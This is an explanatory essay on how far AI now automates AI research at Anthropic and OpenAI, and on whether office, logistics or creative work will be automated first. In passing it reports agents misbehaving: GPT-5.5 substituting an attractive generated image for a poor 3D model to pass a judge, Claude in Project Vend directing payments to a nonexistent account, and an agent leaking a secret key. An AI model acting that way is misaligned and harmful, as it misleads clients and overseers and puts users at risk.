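In May 2026 Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code that Anthropic merged into the shared code it uses, according to the company's *When AI builds itself*. Claude's share had been in the low single digits before February 2025, when Anthropic released its coding agent, Claude Code. The company's leaders have also spoken of 90 per cent or more, but that figure includes scripts and experimental code.

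In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as many lines of code a day as in 2024. If Claude wrote 80 per cent of them, the other 20 per cent would still be 1.6 times what the typical engineer merged a day in 2024. Engineers are unlikely to be typing more than they did then. Anthropic explains that the remainder includes automatically generated code and some of Claude's lines that its tracking misses, so Claude's true share is probably higher.

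On a broader measure that Anthropic announced in September 2026, Claude "leads" 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1 per cent in February. "Leads" means that Claude completes most of a task from a general request while a person supervises, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* In more than 90 per cent of the work, AI either leads or does large parts of a task under close direction. It does not work fully autonomously in any area that Anthropic measured. The company based these figures on internal records such as Slack messages. About 30,000 agents were working on its main internal platform at any one time in August, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*.

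The same month, OpenAI announced that it had built an "automated research intern". OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines this as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, the agents in OpenAI's research organisation were running for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day a person worked. But over the previous six months, people had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

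The companies choose which of these figures to publish. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, warns that the public learns about automated AI research almost entirely through patchy, voluntary disclosures. Standard tests of AI models can't fill the gap. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) points out that such tests may not reflect how much work the models take over in practice.

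### Which research tasks have agents taken over?

Anthropic took its definition of "leads" from a scale Epoch AI published in June 2026. Economists usually study automation with a US government database that divides about 1,000 jobs into tasks, but the database's task descriptions are too vague for this purpose. One task it lists for computer scientists, for example, is analysing problems to develop solutions involving hardware and software. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) instead lists more than sixty tasks in six groups: deciding what to work on, designing ideas and systems, building code and datasets, running training and tests, analysing results, and communicating them. Epoch AI rated each task by how much current AI automates it.

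| Rating | What AI does |
|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing useful |
| 1 | Helps occasionally, for example with looking things up |
| 2 | Speeds up parts of the task, while a person does most of it |
| 3 | Does large parts under close direction |
| 4 | Does most of the task from a general request, while a person supervises |
| 5 | Does the whole task with little or no human involvement |

Epoch AI acknowledges that the ratings are subjective. An average of them would also be hard to interpret, because a company could reach 4 on fifty tasks and still depend on people for the ten that determine how fast its research goes.

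OpenAI used the same six groups to sort the text that its researchers' agents produced. In January 2026, most of it was code for research and infrastructure. By August, the agents were producing more text in every group, with notable growth in technical help and in monitoring training runs, but high-level planning was still a very small share. Counting text understates the importance of planning, since a decision to abandon a project may take one sentence and save months of work. But OpenAI also reports that people still set priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue.

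Anthropic found a similar contrast between carrying out a fixed task and choosing what to do. In one of its regular tests, Claude has to speed up a program that trains a small AI model. Claude Opus 4 made the program three times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. These speed-ups depend on how inefficient the starting program is, so they don't mean that real training runs became 52 times as fast.

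To test models' judgement, Anthropic collected 129 moments when a researcher working with Claude had taken an unproductive detour. It gave models the work up to that point and asked them to propose the next step. Another copy of Claude, which was shown how the session had ended, compared each proposal with the researcher's choice. It rated Mythos Preview's proposal better in 64 per cent of cases, compared with 51 per cent for the best model of November 2025. In another 127 moments, when the researcher had chosen well, it rated the models' proposals better only about 20 per cent of the time.

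The 64 per cent figure therefore doesn't mean that Mythos Preview has better judgement than Anthropic's researchers. If one decision in ten were a detour, the two results would imply that a model improves on the researcher's choice in about 24 per cent of cases. Such a model would be a useful adviser if the researcher could tell which suggestions to accept.

### How much more research does eight times the code produce?

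Anthropic writes that the eightfold rise in code almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In March 2026 it asked 130 members of its research teams to compare how much they produced with Mythos Preview to how much they would have produced without any AI. The median answer was about four times as much, and the company thought the true figure was somewhat lower.

There are good reasons to distrust such surveys. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report and found that a staff survey provided little evidence about the risk from automated research. It criticised the survey's small sample and its coarse, poorly framed questions. METR's own research had also shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions.

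Outside estimates differ widely. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Ryan Greenblatt guessed in April 2026 that AI helped Anthropic's staff about as much as if they all worked 1.55 times as fast. For research engineering alone, he guessed 1.75 times. Thomas Kwa (2026) of METR argued that coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' output, though some of his colleagues disagree. He started from the eightfold rise in code and assumed each line was as useful as before.

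A simple formula shows how much depends on that assumption. Suppose that a researcher's output is

output = code^c × other work^(1 − c)

where c is the share of working time that coding used to take up. If code rises eightfold and other work stays the same, output rises by a factor of 8^c. That is 2.8 if coding took up half of the time, 2 if it took up a third, and 1.7 if it took up a quarter. If half of the new lines add nothing, the effective rise in code is only fourfold, and the three results fall to 2, 1.6 and 1.4.

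AI-written code may well include many such lines. When writing code takes almost no effort, people ask for programs they would never have bothered to write themselves. A post from Redwood Research argues for this reason that engineers might become less than twice as productive even if AI wrote 90 per cent of their code. But some of the extra work is valuable. In April 2026 Claude made more than 800 fixes at Anthropic that cut one kind of error by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that the job would have taken a person four years, so without Claude nobody would have done it.

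The wider software industry has also produced far more code without a matching rise in finished products. GitHub, the site where most of the world's programmers store their work, recorded about one billion saved changes in 2025. By mid-2026 it was receiving 275 million a week, or about 14 billion a year. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 per cent but software releases by only 30 per cent. A release is closer to what users want than a line of code, though a company can improve a product without releasing it more often.

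### How much faster are the models improving?

The most direct evidence on the overall pace of AI research is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for which Anthropic gave METR access to internal data and staff from 12 August to 29 October. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR concluded that by October the models' ability at well-defined tasks was improving about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The true figure could be between 1.3 and 3 times.

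On Anthropic's index, which combines many test results into one score, the pace had risen 1.9-fold since October 2025, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR is confident that faster growth in computing power did not cause this. It attributes about 80 per cent of the acceleration to the use of AI, though it considers this number very uncertain. On that estimate, if the pace doubled, AI alone would have raised it to 1.8 times its old level.

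The estimates had been rising for some weeks. In September 2026 Anthropic had still found no sustained twofold acceleration that it could attribute to AI. According to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Anthropic's technical report on Claude Opus 5.5, from about the same time, put the overall speed-up at 1.5 times or more. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design their own successors.) The report on a smaller model, Claude Haiku 5.5, put it at 1.7 times. METR's figure is higher because it includes models that Anthropic has not released.

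Unreleased models also help explain why some observers had seen little change. Todd judged in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* (May 2026) that AI had made researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not enough to speed up progress much. Mowshowitz grants that someone looking only at public models could see the old trend continuing, apart from a single jump with Mythos Preview.

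METR's conclusion has several weaknesses, some of which METR acknowledges. The index covers tasks whose results are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the real improvement. The earlier period may also have been unusually slow. Estimates also depend on when the faster period is taken to begin. Anthropic's estimates of the change in trend around Mythos Preview ranged from 1.9-fold to 4.3-fold, depending on which model it chose as the start.

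Outsiders also can't check how METR arrived at 80 per cent, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, one of the company's founders, defended the removal, saying that details of the speed-up are commercially sensitive and could help others go faster. The missing evidence matters because AI was not the only change. Anthropic's workforce tripled in a year, as NDTV's *Entry-Level Tech Hiring Is Slowing At Anthropic. Its Report Explains Why* notes, and more researchers would have sped up progress even without better tools.

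METR's comparison may understate AI's effect in one respect, because Anthropic's engineers already had Claude Code for the last eight months of the earlier period. The eightfold rise in code is relative to 2024, which is another reason not to compare it directly with METR's figure.

### From individual productivity to overall pace

A fourfold gain in individual productivity and a twofold gain in pace can both be true, because AI research also needs computing power. Suppose that researchers become L times as productive while computing power grows as it did before. If a is the output elasticity of labour in research, the pace is multiplied by

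L^a

One estimate in the debate over software-only acceleration gave computing power a weight of two thirds, which leaves a third for labour. The table also shows results for higher labour weights.

| Researchers' productivity (L) | Pace if a = 1/3 | Pace if a = 1/2 | Pace if a = 2/3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.55 (Greenblatt's guess) | 1.16 | 1.24 | 1.34 |
| 2 | 1.26 | 1.41 | 1.59 |
| 4 (median answer in Anthropic's survey) | 1.59 | 2.00 | 2.52 |
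| 12 (highest estimate in later staff polls) | 2.29 | 3.46 | 5.24 |

Greenblatt's guess implies only a modest acceleration, and according to Mowshowitz, he expected a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. For AI to have made research 1.8 times as fast, researchers would have to be 5.8 times as productive if a is a third, 3.2 times if it is a half, and 2.4 times if it is two thirds. METR's result therefore suggests that staff were much more productive by the autumn than Greenblatt guessed in April, or that labour matters more in AI research than the low estimate of its weight assumes. The second possibility would support the view that easier execution brings large gains. METR gave little weight to the twelvefold answers, which employees had put little effort into.

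The share of work that Claude leads also gives a rough estimate of the speed-up. If that 26 per cent took no human time and the rest went on as before, researchers could do the same work in 74 per cent of the time, so they would be 1.35 times as productive. Benjamin Jones's formula, which also allows for a laboratory spending its savings on the remaining tasks, gives 1.83. This is close to METR's figure, but probably by coincidence, because both calculations leave out the time that supervision takes and the way AI speeds up much of the work that it doesn't lead.

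### What limits the pace now?

Human attention has become scarce at Anthropic. Its engineers can't review code as fast as Claude writes it, and the company has far more new ideas and tools than it can pursue. Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* reports, from an Anthropic study of its own workplace, that agents spend about 80 per cent of their session time waiting for a person. In principle, the same sessions could do up to five times as much if people answered at once. Setting up and supervising AI accounted for 22 per cent of interactive sessions in spring 2026, up from 10 per cent the previous autumn. Meetings took up 20 per cent more of each employee's time than a year earlier, according to Inc. Russia.

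Some of these delays may be temporary. An automatic reviewer already reads every proposed code change at Anthropic, and the company estimates that this reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past failures of its website. At OpenAI, several teams used to hold regular sessions to help researchers fix their experiments. Attendance fell as agents took over the troubleshooting, and one team ended its sessions. But a person who is responsible for a result still has to understand it, so an automatic reviewer saves less time in checking research conclusions than in finding bugs.

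Research taste may be a more lasting limit. The AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, treats it separately from coding in its forecasting model. Coding labour and computing power determine how many experiments a company can run, research taste determines how much it learns from each one, and the pace of research depends on the product of the two. If agents tripled the number of experiments but chose them so badly that the company learned half as much from each, research would go only 1.5 times as fast. If scarce chips kept the number of experiments fixed, doubling research taste would still double the pace.

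In such a model, better coding gradually helps less because chips are scarce, while better research taste gets more out of the same chips. Excellent judgement could therefore matter more than a large amount of extra code. According to McCandlish, METR finds that AI can't currently make the most important contributions to model training on its own.

Anthropic argues that this limit matters less than it seems because ideas as large as the transformer come years apart. Most progress in between, it says, comes from making something bigger, finding out what breaks and fixing it, which Claude does well. The findings about training data since 2019 support this view. But the transformer accounts for most of the measured gain in efficiency up to 2023, so a company could make fast progress between large ideas and still depend on people to find the next one.

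OpenAI's figures suggest that computing power is scarce too. In August 2026 its researchers ran more experiments each than in any month since records began in January 2025, but the company also had far more computing power by then, so the agents may explain only part of the increase. Clearer evidence of scarcity came that month, when OpenAI restricted work on its unreleased Astra model for security reasons. In the following week, the number of chips it allocated to training experiments with models of that class fell by 59 per cent, and other models took up about 85 per cent of the freed capacity. Researchers evidently had other experiments waiting for chips. These may have been less valuable than the ones they replaced, so the episode doesn't show how much faster progress would have been with more chips.

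METR saw no evidence of major obstacles in algorithms, computing power or data that would stop progress over the next 12 months. It has little confidence in this conclusion, because its understanding of the obstacles changed several times during the assessment.

Delay may explain part of the gap between code and progress. An improvement that a researcher finds with an agent's help in June may enter a large training run in August and affect a finished model only in the autumn. METR's estimate of the speed-up rose from 1.7 to 1.9 once it included unreleased models, which fits this explanation. If delay were the main reason, the pace would keep rising for some months even if the agents stopped improving, whereas it would level off if attention or chips were the main limit. So far the evidence for a shortage of attention is the most direct, but delay and a shortage of chips could also contribute.

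### Would the companies have hired more engineers?

Some sceptics doubted from the start that automating engineering would speed up AI research much. They argued that if a shortage of engineers had been holding AI companies back, the companies had enough money to hire more until it no longer did. Agents that do the work of ordinary engineers would therefore add little, and research taste and computing power would still limit progress.

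The argument assumes that a company can buy more engineering at a roughly constant price. But good engineers are hard to find and need months to learn a company's code, whereas copies of an agent can start immediately. So a company might be right not to hire a thousand more people and still gain a lot from a thousand agents. Faster agents can also shorten work that has to happen in sequence, which extra staff can't.

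The companies' behaviour since then counts against the sceptics. By mid-August 2026, the median OpenAI researcher by agent use was using more than $600 of computing a day at the prices outside customers pay, or $150,000 over 250 working days. The heaviest tenth used more than $7,000 a day, or $1.75 million a year. OpenAI's own costs are probably lower, but it could have used those chips for experiments or sold their output to customers. It probably wouldn't have given so many of them to agents if more engineering were worth almost nothing.

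Anthropic's hiring suggests that the agents are replacing junior engineers. Junior staff fell from 27 to 9 per cent of its new technical hires after early 2025, although technical hiring grew overall. In April 2026 around a third of its machine-learning managers said they were hiring fewer people because of AI. Managers now look for judgement and independence more than particular technical skills.

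## Will AI take over administration and logistics before creative work?

AI companies were quick to hand programming over to AI, partly because running code quickly shows whether it works. Most office and warehouse work has no such test. Erdil and Barnett's 2025 essay still expected AI to automate ordinary jobs before research, in several waves that most people would notice and that would put many out of work.

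### Whole jobs and parts of jobs

The prediction rests on a view of how researchers spend their time. The Epoch AI essay takes its list of 14 tasks for medical scientists from a US government survey, which ranks them by importance. Erdil and Barnett guessed that six of the tasks need only abstract reasoning (purely linguistic, logical or mathematical ability). Only one of those six, standardising drug dosages and manufacturing procedures, is among the five most important tasks. The other four in the top five include handling toxic materials and preparing tissue samples. An AI that could do the whole job would have to operate software, work with human teams, keep a long project on course and handle equipment. Erdil and Barnett argue that such an AI could already do most other jobs.

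Several of their labels are debatable. They counted teaching students and conferring with health departments as abstract reasoning, although both depend on other people, and left out planning studies and investigating the causes of disease, although much of that work is thinking. Only three abstract tasks would remain if we moved teaching, conferring and advising to coordination, but there would be 11 if we counted everything that isn't plainly manual. Erdil and Barnett also had a language model, GPT-4.5, sort the tasks of 12 research occupations, and its labels also showed a good deal of physical work and complex computer use. But those labels were also guesses, based on short and often vague task descriptions.

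Erdil and Barnett sum up the opposite prediction as "first automate science, then automate everything else". The main reason for it is that computers can check proofs and programs, which makes them good training material. It is harder to check whether an agent calmed an angry customer or chose the right supplier. AI as Normal Technology's *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), a conference talk by a Princeton computer scientist, agrees that AI is much better at tasks with checkable results. But it gives creativity as the prime example of something we can't check, so this reasoning supports early automation of proofs better than early automation of science.

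The two predictions partly concern different things. Erdil and Barnett compare all of research with a large share of ordinary work. This comparison favours their view that ordinary work will be automated first, because AI can't do a whole research job until it can do the hardest task in it. But Erdil wrote in 2024 that the abstract parts of mathematics and science would be among the earlier tasks AI automates. Their argument is also weaker for research that needs no laboratory, so AI could replace theoretical mathematicians before it replaces plumbers. The order also depends on what AI can do when it arrives. In the *Genius on Demand* model, AI displaces routine workers late because it arrives with a genius's abilities.

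### Why economists expected routine work to go first

In *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change* (2003), the economists David Autor, Frank Levy and Richard Murnane called a task routine if a programmer could write explicit rules for it. They argued that computers could replace people at record-keeping, calculation and repetitive assembly, but would assist people who formed hypotheses, wrote legal arguments or managed others. Nobody could state the rules for doing those things well. Cleaning and truck driving were also hard to reduce to rules, so computers would have little effect on them. The theory fitted American employment from the 1970s through the 1990s.

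Language models learn from examples, so nobody has to write down the rules for a good summary or a persuasive letter. Epoch AI's *What AI can currently do is not the story* describes how this overturned a well-known 2013 forecast by Carl Frey and Michael Osborne, who had assumed that programmers would need to plan for every contingency. The supply of examples now matters more than whether anyone can state the rules. The internet has a lot of mathematics and legal writing, but very little that shows someone correcting an order in a company's purchasing system.

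Older software has already taken over much of the work that follows rules. A payroll program calculates everyone's wages, and the payroll clerk deals with the employee whose hours don't match the rota. The remaining part of a routine job is therefore often the part nobody could write rules for.

The roboticist Hans Moravec had a different reason to doubt that simple work would be automated first. He wrote in 1988 that it was fairly easy to make computers play checkers or do well on intelligence tests, but difficult or impossible to give them the perception and mobility of a one-year-old. This is known as Moravec's paradox, and Erdil (2024), in *Moravec's paradox and its implications*, explains it through evolution. The human genome holds a few hundred megabytes of information, far too little to specify the brain's connections, which would take roughly 100 terabytes, so evolution can only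 have improved how the brain learns. It had a very long time to do this for sight and movement, which affected survival, and little time for mathematics.

People differ little in abilities that evolution has highly refined, so those abilities look easy. Erdil therefore suggests a rough rule that AI will probably learn a task sooner if the best people far outperform typical ones after the same training. By this rule, AI should automate research reasoning, software, novels, digital art and parts of senior management before plumbing and surgery.

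AI as Normal Technology's *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* criticises the use of the paradox for forecasting, partly because we tend to remember the tasks on which people and machines differ. Sorting a short list is easy for both and predicting next year's share prices is hard for both, so neither is a memorable example. The paradox is also little help in predicting how well AI will use office software, which, apart from some eyesight, requires no skill that our ancestors needed.

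### Mathematics and expense claims

In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent on FrontierMath Tier 4, Epoch AI's set of research-level mathematics problems whose answers a computer can check. Agents had done much worse at office work in June, when XLANG Lab at the University of Hong Kong published *OSWorld 2.0* (2026). This benchmark has 108 computer tasks, which take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours. The best agent, running on Claude Opus 4.8, completed 20.6 per cent of them.

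In one task, the agent has to submit an expense claim by reading the company's guidelines, finding receipts in an email account, matching them to bank charges and copying the employee's details from an earlier report. A new email may change the claim halfway through, and the agent should ask the user about an inconsistency before it submits anything. Agents usually failed because they forgot requirements, missed messages, guessed when they should have asked or did not check the result. They seldom failed because they couldn't click or write code. They spent less than 7 per cent of their effort on recovering from mistakes.

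Later scores are easy to misread because *OSWorld 2.0* has two measures, which the table lists separately. An agent completes a task only if it passes every checkpoint, and each task has about 27. The partial score is the average share of checkpoints passed, according to Epoch AI's *OSWorld 2.0*.

| System | Tasks fully completed | Partial score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 (June 2026) | 20.6% | 54.8% |
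| GPT-5.6 Sol | 27.3% | 62.7% |
| Claude Opus 5, lower result | 31.4% | 68.3% |
| Claude Fable 5.1, modified tasks and grading | 41.7% | 77.9% |
| Claude Opus 5, higher result | 44.3% | 77.7% |

Both Opus 5 results used the model's highest effort setting and come from Snorkel AI's *OSWorld 2.0*, a leaderboard run by a company that helped develop the benchmark. The leaderboard doesn't explain why the two results differ. Steel.dev's *OSWorld 2.0*, an independent tracker, notes that an August release changed some tasks and their grading, which may partly explain the difference. The 72.6 per cent for Astra in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* is a partial score on a subset of the tasks, so it doesn't mean Astra finished nearly three quarters of them. The full completion rate has risen by at least half since June and may have doubled, but most tasks still end with something wrong or missing.

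In June this was also expensive. An attempt with Opus 4.8 cost about $72, or roughly $350 per completed task, far more than most clerks earn in 1.6 hours. MiniMax M3, a much cheaper model, cost about $52 per completed task, but it completed fewer than one task in twenty. With either model, someone would still have had to check which attempts had succeeded.

Benchmark designers choose how difficult to make their tests, so these percentages don't measure how much harder expense claims are than mathematics. Astra solved only 3 per cent of the unsolved Erdős problems in Epoch AI's benchmark run, and using that test instead would make mathematics look far behind. Comparing each test with what people can do is more informative. Most office workers can file an expense claim and very few people can solve a Tier 4 problem, yet on these two tests AI first learned the task that is harder for people.

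Other tests of business work support the same conclusion. On Snorkel AI's benchmarks, the best agents passed 18 per cent of tasks in revenue operations, 25 per cent in finance and 28 per cent in manufacturing, where they had to make decisions from scattered plant and supplier records. The best agent passed 68 per cent on a separate benchmark of scientific computing tasks drawn from researchers' own work. Snorkel AI sells data and evaluations to AI developers, so it benefits when tests reveal weaknesses.

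Agents did far better on GDPval, OpenAI's test of realistic tasks from many occupations. By early 2026, GPT-5.2 had matched industry experts on it. But each GDPval task comes with the necessary files and requires one piece of finished work. *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) concludes that a high score doesn't mean AI could do a whole job, because the tasks are too self-contained. The expense claim, by contrast, is difficult mostly because the agent has to find the right information and notice when it changes.

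Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) reports a small experiment on one staff member's work, in which AI did better at writing an article than at posting one online. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote a readable article from supplied data, although it had so many small errors that the staff member would rather have started again. The other task was to move a finished article from Google Docs to two websites, a dull job that takes about two hours. Claude couldn't copy the whole text at once, while ChatGPT's agent copied it but made up the footnotes. The essay also cites METR's finding that the tasks AI can complete are 40 to 100 times shorter when they involve looking at a screen than in METR's main results, which mostly concern software. The length of task AI can complete was growing at about the same rate in both cases, so agents may reach today's software results on screen tasks within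 a few years.

Running a business requires decisions as well as clerical work. In a 2025 experiment called Project Vend, Anthropic let Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in its San Francisco office for about a month. Claude found suppliers and took special orders, but it also sold metal cubes below cost, gave discounts to people who talked it into them and told customers to pay into an account that did not exist. Later that year, newer models with better tools mostly stopped losing money. Part of the improvement came from making Claude look up costs and delivery times before it quoted a price.

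### Can AI complete creative commissions?

The Remote Labor Index tests whether AI agents can complete freelance projects, many of them creative, such as animation, architecture, graphic design and audio. Clients had paid a total of $144,000 for its 240 projects. Human judges decide whether a client would find the AI's work at least as good as the professional's. The best agent met that standard in 2.5 per cent of projects when the index appeared in 2025. By mid-2026 Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8 per cent, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. (The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* gives an earlier figure of 16.1 per cent, which covered 218 of the projects.) According to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, the index leaves out physical work and projects that involve talking to the client.

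Creative work is also hard to check. The Center for AI Safety built an automatic judge that opened the files and inspected them as a client might. It passed 17.9 per cent of GPT-5.5's projects, while human judges passed 6.3 per cent. In one project, GPT-5.5 had produced a poor 3D model of a bathroom and used an image generator to make an attractive picture of a different bathroom. Training a model to pass such a judge's checks might produce more pictures of this kind. The difficulty of checking helps explain why AI is so much further behind on complete creative commissions than in mathematics, although it can produce a striking image in seconds.

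### What have firms handed over?

The Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis (2026), in *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future*, reports that the share of American firms using AI rose from 18 to 22 per cent in eight months, based on a US Census Bureau question. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, 40 per cent of companies with revenue above $1 billion were scaling up their use of agents, compared with 27 per cent a year earlier. Yet the share of firms reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37 per cent. Most firms in a survey of nearly 6,000 executives by the economist Nick Bloom had also noticed little measurable effect, according to a press release from Upwork (2026), a freelance marketplace he advises. Bloom was one of the researchers behind the Indian textile experiment.

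Firms have mostly handed over narrow parts of a process:

- In customer support, the Swedish payments company Klarna announced in 2024 that its AI assistant was doing the work of 700 agents. A year later it began to recruit people again because it was unhappy with the quality.
- In clerical work, IBM's chief executive said in 2025 that AI had replaced a couple of hundred human-resources staff, while the company hired more programmers and salespeople.
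- In purchasing, Walmart has used a chatbot to negotiate terms with smaller suppliers since 2021, and in early trials it reached agreement with about two thirds of those it approached.
- In logistics, Amazon had more than a million warehouse robots by mid-2025 and still employed over a million people.

These are the companies' own accounts, and none shows that a whole department now runs without people. A count of tasks handed over to AI can also mislead, because a firm may later take some back, as Klarna did.

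Evidence on employment is mixed. According to the Center for AI Safety's *The AI Wage Loss Dashboard Is Live*, the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas counted more than 100,000 job cuts that American companies attributed to AI in the first half of 2026. That is about 1 per cent of all layoffs and dismissals in the period, since American employers lay off or dismiss more than 1.5 million people in a typical month. The count misses job cuts at companies that don't mention AI, and includes some that may have had other causes. AI as Normal Technology looked at layoffs of software engineers that companies blamed on AI, and found that every company was under financial pressure.

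AI may affect young workers first. *No Widespread Displacement* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) found that employment among 22-to-25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19 per cent below that of their peers. Those jobs include both customer service and programming, so this doesn't show that AI is taking over routine work first.

Those who expect jobs to survive point to earlier technologies. AI as Normal Technology notes that radiologist jobs have increased since a famous prediction that they would disappear, and that the number of translators has stayed roughly stable although machine translation came close to human quality nearly ten years ago. Cash machines made bank branches cheaper to run, so banks opened more of them and hired more tellers. But the number of tellers fell after about 2010, when customers moved to online banking and needed fewer branches. A technology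 that speeds up part of a job can raise employment for decades before another technology makes the job unnecessary.

### Why work that looks routine is hard to hand over

Exceptions take up a disproportionate amount of time when AI can't identify them. Suppose a clerk needs five minutes for each of 1,000 invoices, or about 83 hours in total. If AI handles 900 correctly and flags the other 100, the clerk has about 8 hours of work left. If it gets the same 900 right but can't tell which 100 are wrong, someone has to check every invoice. At two minutes per check, plus five minutes to redo each wrong invoice, that takes about 42 hours. The AI is 90 per cent accurate in both cases, but it saves about 90 per cent of the clerk's time in the first case and only half in the second.

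AI as Normal Technology points out that most tests of agents don't distinguish these two cases. It measures reliability separately, for instance by checking whether an agent gives the same answer twice and whether it detects its own failures. Over about two years, accuracy rose sharply but reliability improved by only five or ten percentage points. This slow progress could explain why firms see impressive demonstrations but modest savings.

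A person or company also has to answer for the result. In one *OSWorld 2.0* task, an agent uploaded a software project successfully but published a secret access key along with it. Such a mistake can cost far more than the agent saved. *AI as Normal Technology* argues that, for now, an agent can have any two of three properties: it can be general-purpose, work without supervision, or handle high-stakes tasks. Walmart's chatbot fits this rule, since it works alone but only negotiates terms with smaller suppliers. Hospital billing or factory ordering may consist of simple steps, but a small error repeated thousands of times can be very costly.

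Access to computer systems is another obstacle. Many companies keep records in old programs designed for a person with a mouse, and some websites block automated visitors. The benchmark *OSWorld 2.0* avoided such blocks by using its own copies of 31 websites. In a real firm, someone also has to decide what an agent may read, change and pay for. Companies can avoid some of these problems by giving agents direct access to the data instead of making them work through a screen. GPT-5.5 already did 78 per cent of its work on the benchmark through code and files.

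Such changes may take a long time. Factories first put electric motors where the steam engine had been, and gained little. *AI as Normal Technology* says it took 40 years to rearrange factories around electricity, and predicts a similar delay with AI. The delay may be shorter for office work, because a company can replace a claims form much faster than a building.

In logistics, a person or machine must also move the goods. An agent can reorder stock at once, but it can't unload a lorry or notice that a pallet is wet. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) finds that robots still struggle in unstructured environments. Driverless vehicles are the notable exception, with large fleets on the road and promising early safety records. They also reverse the order described by Autor, Levy and Murnane, who gave driving as an example of work that computers could not do.

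### How the 2025 prediction has done so far

Erdil and Barnett were right that AI would need much more than reasoning ability to do routine digital work. They wrote that the ability to browse, operate commercial software and do standard office tasks would matter more than "Nobel Laureate"-level reasoning, and agents still fail at these tasks. But these failures have also delayed the automation of the ordinary jobs that they expected AI to take over before research. If the share of tasks that agents fully complete on *OSWorld 2.0* keeps rising as it has since June, their predicted order could still prove right within a few years.

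Coordination has changed least. Agents can write to a supplier or answer a customer, but firms still rely on people to settle disputes, approve unusual payments and decide whom to trust. Erdil and Barnett listed coordination with human teams among the skills that full automation of research requires. A purchasing manager needs the same skill, so AI's lack of it delays the automation of both kinds of job and is little evidence of which will be automated first.

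Few robots can do what a laboratory technician does, which supports their case against the idea that AI will soon run whole laboratories. But the difficulty of automating physical work also counts against their claim that many common jobs would be automated before research, because many of those jobs need hands. Their examples include retail workers, who stock shelves as well as take payments.

AI has made single images, drafts and short clips cheap, but agents still can't complete most creative commissions. On Upwork, the number of new contracts for generative AI and creative production rose by 90 per cent in a year while earnings per contract fell by 13 per cent, which implies that clients spent about 65 per cent more on such work. Freelancers who did more complex work with AI earned 45 per cent more than a year earlier. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a study with Upwork from November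 2026, also finds larger budgets for projects that involve AI. Both companies profit from this kind of work, but their figures suggest that AI has so far made creative tasks cheaper but that people are still needed to organise them.

Mathematics fits the prediction worst. OpenAI published hundreds of new results in October 2026, before automation had displaced ordinary workers on a large scale. This contradicts Erdil and Barnett's expectation that the public would see mass automation of ordinary jobs before scientific breakthroughs, at least in a field where a computer can check the answers. But they were writing about research as a whole, so the mathematical results don't refute them, and agents given open-ended AI research projects that same year showed poor judgement.
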